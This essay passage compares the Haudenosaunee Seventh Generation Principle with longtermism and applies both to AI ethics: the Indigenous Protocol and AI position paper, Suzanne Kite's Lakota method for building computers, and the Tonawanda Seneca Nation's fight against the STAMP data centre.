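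This is a good argument against anyone who expects the principle to settle how much to build and how much to save. It works less well against a rule about permanent damage, since people in 2200 will certainly need clean water. The critical essay reduces our obligation to "don't foreclose options", and MacAskill similarly advises that when effects are uncertain, we should do what looks good under many assumptions, keep options open and learn more. Wood could fairly answer that a highway forecloses options too. Someone still has to judge which losses matter, since neither view provides a formula.

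Uncertainty is a greater problem for longtermists because they look much further ahead. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance that later events will cancel the effect of something done today. The chance that the effect remains is 17% after 175 years, but only about one in 23,000 after a thousand. Hyde (2023) questions whether history is fragile enough for people to redirect it so far in advance. Longtermists reply by looking for events whose effects don't fade, the clearest example being extinction.

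### Where they agree and disagree about AI

Many longtermists worry about artificial intelligence because they think it could cause extinction or give a few people permanent control. If either happened this century, it would fall within both the seven-generation and the longtermist horizon, and people now alive would be harmed. According to Time, MacAskill puts the chance that civilisation ends this century, from any cause, at 1% or more. If that meant everyone's death, a 1% chance would mean 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. A council could act on that figure without considering the unborn. Both a chief and a longtermist could refuse to let a company build a system it couldn't control.

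Longtermists and followers of the Seventh Generation Principle would disagree about making large sacrifices for a very small reduction in risk, such as lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million through a safety programme.

| Who counts | Number of people | Expected lives saved or made possible |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| The living and those born in the next 175 years | 22 billion | 22,000 |
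| The living and those born in the next million years | 80 trillion | 80 million |

If the same money could save a million people from disease, someone who looked seven generations ahead would spend it on disease, while someone who gave equal weight to everyone over a million years would choose the safety programme. MacAskill's definition of longtermism doesn't require choosing the safety programme, because it makes the long-term future only *a* key priority and he lets people favour the living. Strong longtermism makes that choice much harder to avoid, because it treats the future as *the* key priority. A chief might also refuse to use most of the table, arguing that people who are never born have not lost anything.

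The principle and longtermism also differ over giving up a technology permanently. *Radical longtermism* calls for moratoriums on dangerous technologies and accuses longtermists of refusing to consider one on advanced AI because they may need it to settle the galaxy. That is unfair to some longtermists, since the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation, called for a six-month pause in March 2023. But a longtermist who thinks AI could make trillions of good lives possible would have much more to lose from a permanent ban than a chief whose people already live well.

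### Future Design

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo learned about seventh-generation decision-making on a visit to the United States. It reportedly inspired him to create Future Design, a movement in which some participants in a decision speak for future people.

Kamijo and colleagues, including Saijo, tested the method in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). They divided participants into groups of three, each representing one generation. Each group chose between an option that paid them more but reduced what the next group could earn and a sustainable option that paid them less but didn't reduce the next group's earnings. In some groups, one member spoke for future generations and negotiated with the other two. In those groups, 60% of participants chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% in groups without a spokesperson.

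The experiment shows that giving someone this role can change what a group decides. Part of the effect is unsurprising, because one of the three negotiators had the job of arguing for later groups. The game also removed the difficulty that Wood raises, since everyone knew that the next group wanted money and how much each choice would cost it.

A spokesperson for real future people has to guess what they want, and may attribute his or her own opinions to them. MacDonald tried something similar on his own by imagining a conversation with his descendants, in which they told him that people today drive too much and that he should be wary of longtermists.

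Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) ran a field experiment in Bangladesh with the same kind of game. Most people in rural areas chose the sustainable option, but most people in the capital, Dhaka, did not. This suggests that the 28% in the Japanese laboratory is a poor guide to how people elsewhere treat the next generation when nobody is speaking for it, although the experiment did not directly repeat the test with spokespeople.

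## How the principle is used in AI ethics and governance

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) is a collection of guidelines, essays, stories and software notes, mostly by Indigenous artists, scholars and engineers. Jason Edward Lewis, who teaches computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, edited it after two workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019. In her essay, the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite describes looking seven generations ahead as a Lakota teaching that bears on how to build a computer. Other contributors mention the Haudenosaunee for their way of reaching decisions rather than for this principle. In western New York, meanwhile, a Haudenosaunee nation is fighting plans for a data centre beside its land.

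### The position paper

Thirty-five people accepted invitations to the first workshop, on 1 and 2 March, and thirteen took part in the second, an eight-day writing residency that began on 26 May. They set out to answer "from an Indigenous perspective, what should our relationship with AI be?" In the position paper, they say that none of them speaks for a whole community and that no single Indigenous perspective exists, because each people's knowledge comes from a particular territory.

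"Protocol" here means the customary rules for starting, keeping and changing relationships with people and other beings. The contributors argue that developers are building a relationship, even if they think of it as a tool, and should look after it. Some would include AI systems among a community's relatives, on terms that each community would set for itself.

The paper opens with seven guidelines for developers. Under these guidelines, developers should design a system with a specific community, answer to that community first, and leave it in control of its own data. They should base the rules for AI on the community's protocols, design systems that reflect how humans and non-humans depend on one another, and recognise that all computing carries the culture of the people who made it. They should also judge the whole supply chain, from mining materials to returning them to the earth, by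 the "do-no-harm" rule.

None of the guidelines specifies how far ahead developers must look. A rule against harm with no time limit also covers harms that arrive after the seventh generation, so this omission may matter less than it seems. But a number gives developers a reason to keep looking for harms when they could otherwise easily stop at the ones they already see.

Other parts of the paper do look ahead, by different amounts.

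| Part of the paper | What it concerns | How far ahead | Whose teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the guidelines | Passing on knowledge, ceremony and practice between generations | No figure | None named |
| Exercise at the first workshop | A community gathering that includes an AI | 50 to 100 years, or two to four generations | Each participant's own |
| "Quartet", a story and poems by Lewis | An AI whose first duty is to preserve abundance for future generations | No figure | Hawaiian |
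| Lewis's essay on the workshops | Whether AI devices will "be there for our seventh-generation descendants" | Seventh generation | None named |
| Kite's essay | Decisions about building technology | Seven generations | Lakota |

Lewis asks whether the machines will be there to help the seventh generation, whereas Lyons asked in 1980 what that generation would have. No computer lasts 175 years, so a community could only answer yes to Lewis if each generation rebuilt the system and taught the next one how. In Hawaiʻi, passing on the language is already difficult. The historian Noelani Arista, writing in the same collection, cites an estimate that fewer than 300 native speakers of Hawaiian remain.

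The notes from the first workshop list a "Haudenosaunee Structure of Consensus" among ideas for governing AI, with rules based on peace, power and righteousness. Lewis imagines governance software modelled on Haudenosaunee politics. Ashley Cordes, a Coquille media scholar, describes wampum belts as arguably digital, because the beads form a code that people can read. These contributors were interested in how the Haudenosaunee make and record decisions. The notes don't develop the consensus structure, but a body overseeing AI could copy the Grand Council's fixed order of debate much more directly than a maxim about future generations.

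### Kite's sweat lodge

Kite wrote "How to Build Anything Ethically" in discussion with her cousin Corey Stover, her aunt Melita Stover Janis and the Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan. She says it draws on her family's teachings and doesn't represent all Lakota. Its model for building a computer is the sweat lodge, a frame of willow poles where people pray in the steam from heated stones. Lakota people treat those stones as Grandmothers and Grandfathers with an inner life. Kite asks readers at what point they would give a computer's materials any respect, though she doesn't ask them to think of the computer as sacred.

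Building something in a "Good Way", the Lakota term for ethical protocol, begins with an apprenticeship. Just as a lodge builder first tends the fire for someone else, a computer builder would first study with a committee of people who know about computation, ethics and mining.

The builder then asks whether anyone needs the thing being built. A lodge meets a need for purification, prayer or medicine. Kite answers that the computer will house an AI program. This is the weakest step in her method because it doesn't explain why anyone needs the program, which a council considering a data centre would want to know first.

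Next, the builder identifies everyone the work affects. A technology company would count its directors, shareholders, employees and customers. Kite adds the people who live where the raw materials come from, the people who transport and assemble them, and the materials themselves.

People who take materials must give something in return. Someone who cuts the sixteen willows for a lodge offers tobacco, or a piece of hair if there is no tobacco. For a computer, Kite proposes paying fair wages to the people involved and repairing the land.

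The comparison is loosest during construction, where the fire corresponds to the processor and the songs to the algorithms. It becomes practical again at the end, when the builder announces the finished computer to the people it affects, names it, and explains what it is and why it exists. The builder must design the computer so that people can repair, reuse and recycle it, and remains responsible for it after it stops working.

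A complete AI system needs more than a computer, so Kite proposes eight "protocol streams", including data collection, programming, and oversight. The builder asks the same eleven questions in each stream.

The magnet in a hard drive is a good test of these steps, though Kite doesn't follow any single part through them. It contains neodymium, a metal that companies mine for hard drives, as Cordes notes. The builder would first ask whether a used drive would do. If not, he would find out who mines the ore and who lives near the refinery, what they receive, and how the payment affects them. He would then fit the magnet so that it could later be removed whole, and arrange for someone to remove it.

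Under Stover's test, the hardest to meet, people shouldn't take what "can't be replaced in a reasonable amount of time". Ore, unlike willows, doesn't grow back, so on a strict reading no wage could justify mining it for a new magnet. Kite seems to accept this, since she wants research into devices that use no new materials. She admits that some of her proposals are not yet possible.

If magnets last five years, recyclers would have to recover about 98% of the metal each time for half of it to reach the seventh generation, 175 years later. If they recover 90% each time, 48% is left after seven rounds, or 35 years, and only 2.5% after 175 years.

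Kite also writes that her protocols are a way to plan for "Seven Generations of AI into the future". If developers replace a model every year, a company could plan for seven generations of AI by looking only seven years ahead, whereas seven human generations, at 25 years each, span 175 years.

In the same essay, Stover is clearly counting generations of people when he says that the Lakota look ahead to make sure that seven generations are "provided for through the Earth". This is the all-seven reading. The two statements are compatible if the builders of each new model consider its effects on people over the following 175 years. But on its own, "Seven Generations of AI" would let a developer keep the language of the teaching while shortening its time horizon by 96%.

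According to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, the workshops later led to a research programme called Abundant Intelligences. In November 2023, the University of Waterloo posted a talk by Kite with the same title as her essay. A teaching page hosted by the City University of New York outlines a 60-to-90-minute class based on it and credits the method to Lakota ideas about what it means to exist.

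### The Tonawanda Seneca Nation and the STAMP data centre

The Tonawanda Seneca Nation belongs to the Haudenosaunee confederacy. Its reservation borders the site of a proposed data centre in the town of Alabama, New York, according to Orleans Hub's *Allies of Tonawanda Seneca Nation strongly oppose ‘monstrous data center’*. The site is part of the 1,250-acre Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP). The Nation has opposed industry there since 2005, according to Central Current's *What Haudenosaunee resistance to reindustrialization means for ancestral lands*.

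On 1 July 2025 the Nation and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, sued the Genesee County Economic Development Center, the local agency developing the park. The agency had approved nearly $472 million in subsidies for a $6.3 billion data centre. According to Rochester Beacon's *STAMP project faces new legal challenge* (2025), the suit alleges that the agency broke the state's environmental review law by approving them.

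The data centre company Stream withdrew one plan and submitted another. The new plan is for a 500-megawatt complex with 2.2 million square feet of floor space, according to NY Renews' *Tell NYSDEC to take lead agency status for Project Double Reed*, a campaign page opposing it. Running constantly at full power, the complex would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 400,000 American homes. Stream asked for $1.46 billion in subsidies, more than three times the 2025 figure, according to NY Renews' *Public comments on STREAM US Data Centers STAMP data center complex*.

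Christine Abrams, the Nation's administrator, told Central Current that its people have treaties with the United States and are "fighting for our way of life". Much of that life depends on the Big Woods, where Haudenosaunee people hunt, fish and gather medicines. The Tonawanda Seneca have passed down knowledge of these medicines for centuries, according to Earthjustice's *Stopping a Proposed Manufacturing Megasite Near the Tonawanda Seneca Nation’s Land*.

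Chief Roger Hill has come close to stating the principle. "We are responsible for protecting our land, community, and future generations" from industrial harm, he says in Earthjustice's *Tonawanda Seneca Nation Files Lawsuit Challenging Industrial Sewage Pipeline*. He was talking about a wastewater pipeline for the park, not the data centre, but he was describing his duty as a Haudenosaunee chief towards the unborn and applying it to the land where the data centre would stand. Like section 28 of the Parker version, his sentence doesn't specify how many generations.

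A number would make little difference here. The computers in a data centre wear out within years, and the building may last a few decades, so most of the next seven generations would get no direct use from it. If noise and traffic drive the animals out of the woods, or people stop gathering medicines there, the loss could last much longer. People keep their knowledge of medicines by using it, so a generation that cannot gather them may have no knowledge to pass on. There is therefore a reason to object under all three ways of counting.

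The people who gain from the project would not be the people who lose by it. A supporter could argue that tax revenue and jobs also benefit grandchildren, as Wood did about the highways. But the Nation has not agreed to trade its woods for the county's revenue, and Lyons's standard concerns what a people's own descendants will enjoy.

The Nation has also demanded that the state's Department of Environmental Conservation take over the environmental review, NY Renews reports. The Economic Development Center is currently both promoting the park and taking comments on the project's environmental application. A clan mother can't correct a county agency, but an independent reviewer could do part of her job. State law doesn't, however, make that reviewer a trustee for the seventh generation.

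New York has since introduced a moratorium on data centres. In Orleans Hub's *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers*, the Nation's supporters call it "an appropriate response" to worries about the largest centres.

### The charge of cherry-picking

The workshop organisers wrote in the position paper that outsiders often misuse Indigenous knowledge through misunderstanding and "self-interested 'cherry-picking'". To prevent this, the participants kept their recordings private and agreed to review the text before publication, so that knowledge meant only for the group would stay within it.

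A company that quotes the seventh generation in its AI policy, much as a detergent company once took its name from it, is open to an obvious criticism. A board of directors has nobody like a clan mother to enforce the principle, so adopting the wording gains the board a reputation for foresight without any new obligation. Councilmembers Mary Lupien and Stanley Martin make a similar complaint about STAMP, writing that "Land acknowledgments without action are empty" in a letter reproduced in the Town of Alabama's *Q and A Appendix* (2026).

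Even people with the right knowledge and motives can struggle to do more than add Indigenous ideas to a finished system. At the second workshop, an all-Indigenous team spent a week building Hua Kiʻi, an app that gives the Hawaiian word for an object in a photograph. They had no time to train their own model, so they used an English one that recognised 90 kinds of object, including skis, for which they found no Hawaiian word. In the position paper, they describe the result as "an English AI app with a veneer of Hawaiian". A company that adds a line about the seventh generation after designing its product is likely to achieve less.

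The best reply in favor of general use is that Lyons himself wanted world leaders to adopt the practice. The position paper's contributors also expect their guidelines to be useful outside Indigenous communities. Companies outside those communities build most AI systems, so a teaching that only Haudenosaunee chiefs could use would do little to restrain them.

This is a good defence of adopting the duty, but not of quoting it and then ignoring it, because Lyons was asking leaders to change how they make decisions. His invitation also doesn't settle what outsiders may do with Lakota or Anishinaabe teachings, which were not his to offer. A company could avoid borrowing a nation's prestige by deciding to consider people 175 years from now without claiming anyone's authority for it, though it ought to credit Lyons if it learned the idea from him.

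The contributors also object to scholars who merge distinct peoples into one. Kite comes close to this when she writes that "many Indigenous decision-making processes" look seven generations ahead, but she then explains the teaching through her own relatives and names each of them. The guidelines respond to the objection by describing "Indigenous" as "connective tissue rather than descriptive skin", a word that lets different peoples cooperate without claiming to be the same.

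Treating Indigenous nations as one can change what the principle forbids. For example, if a data centre would cover a community's graves, Deloria's way of counting generations gives a reason to object, but Stover's does not. A company that credits the principle to Indigenous peoples in general can choose whichever count suits its site.
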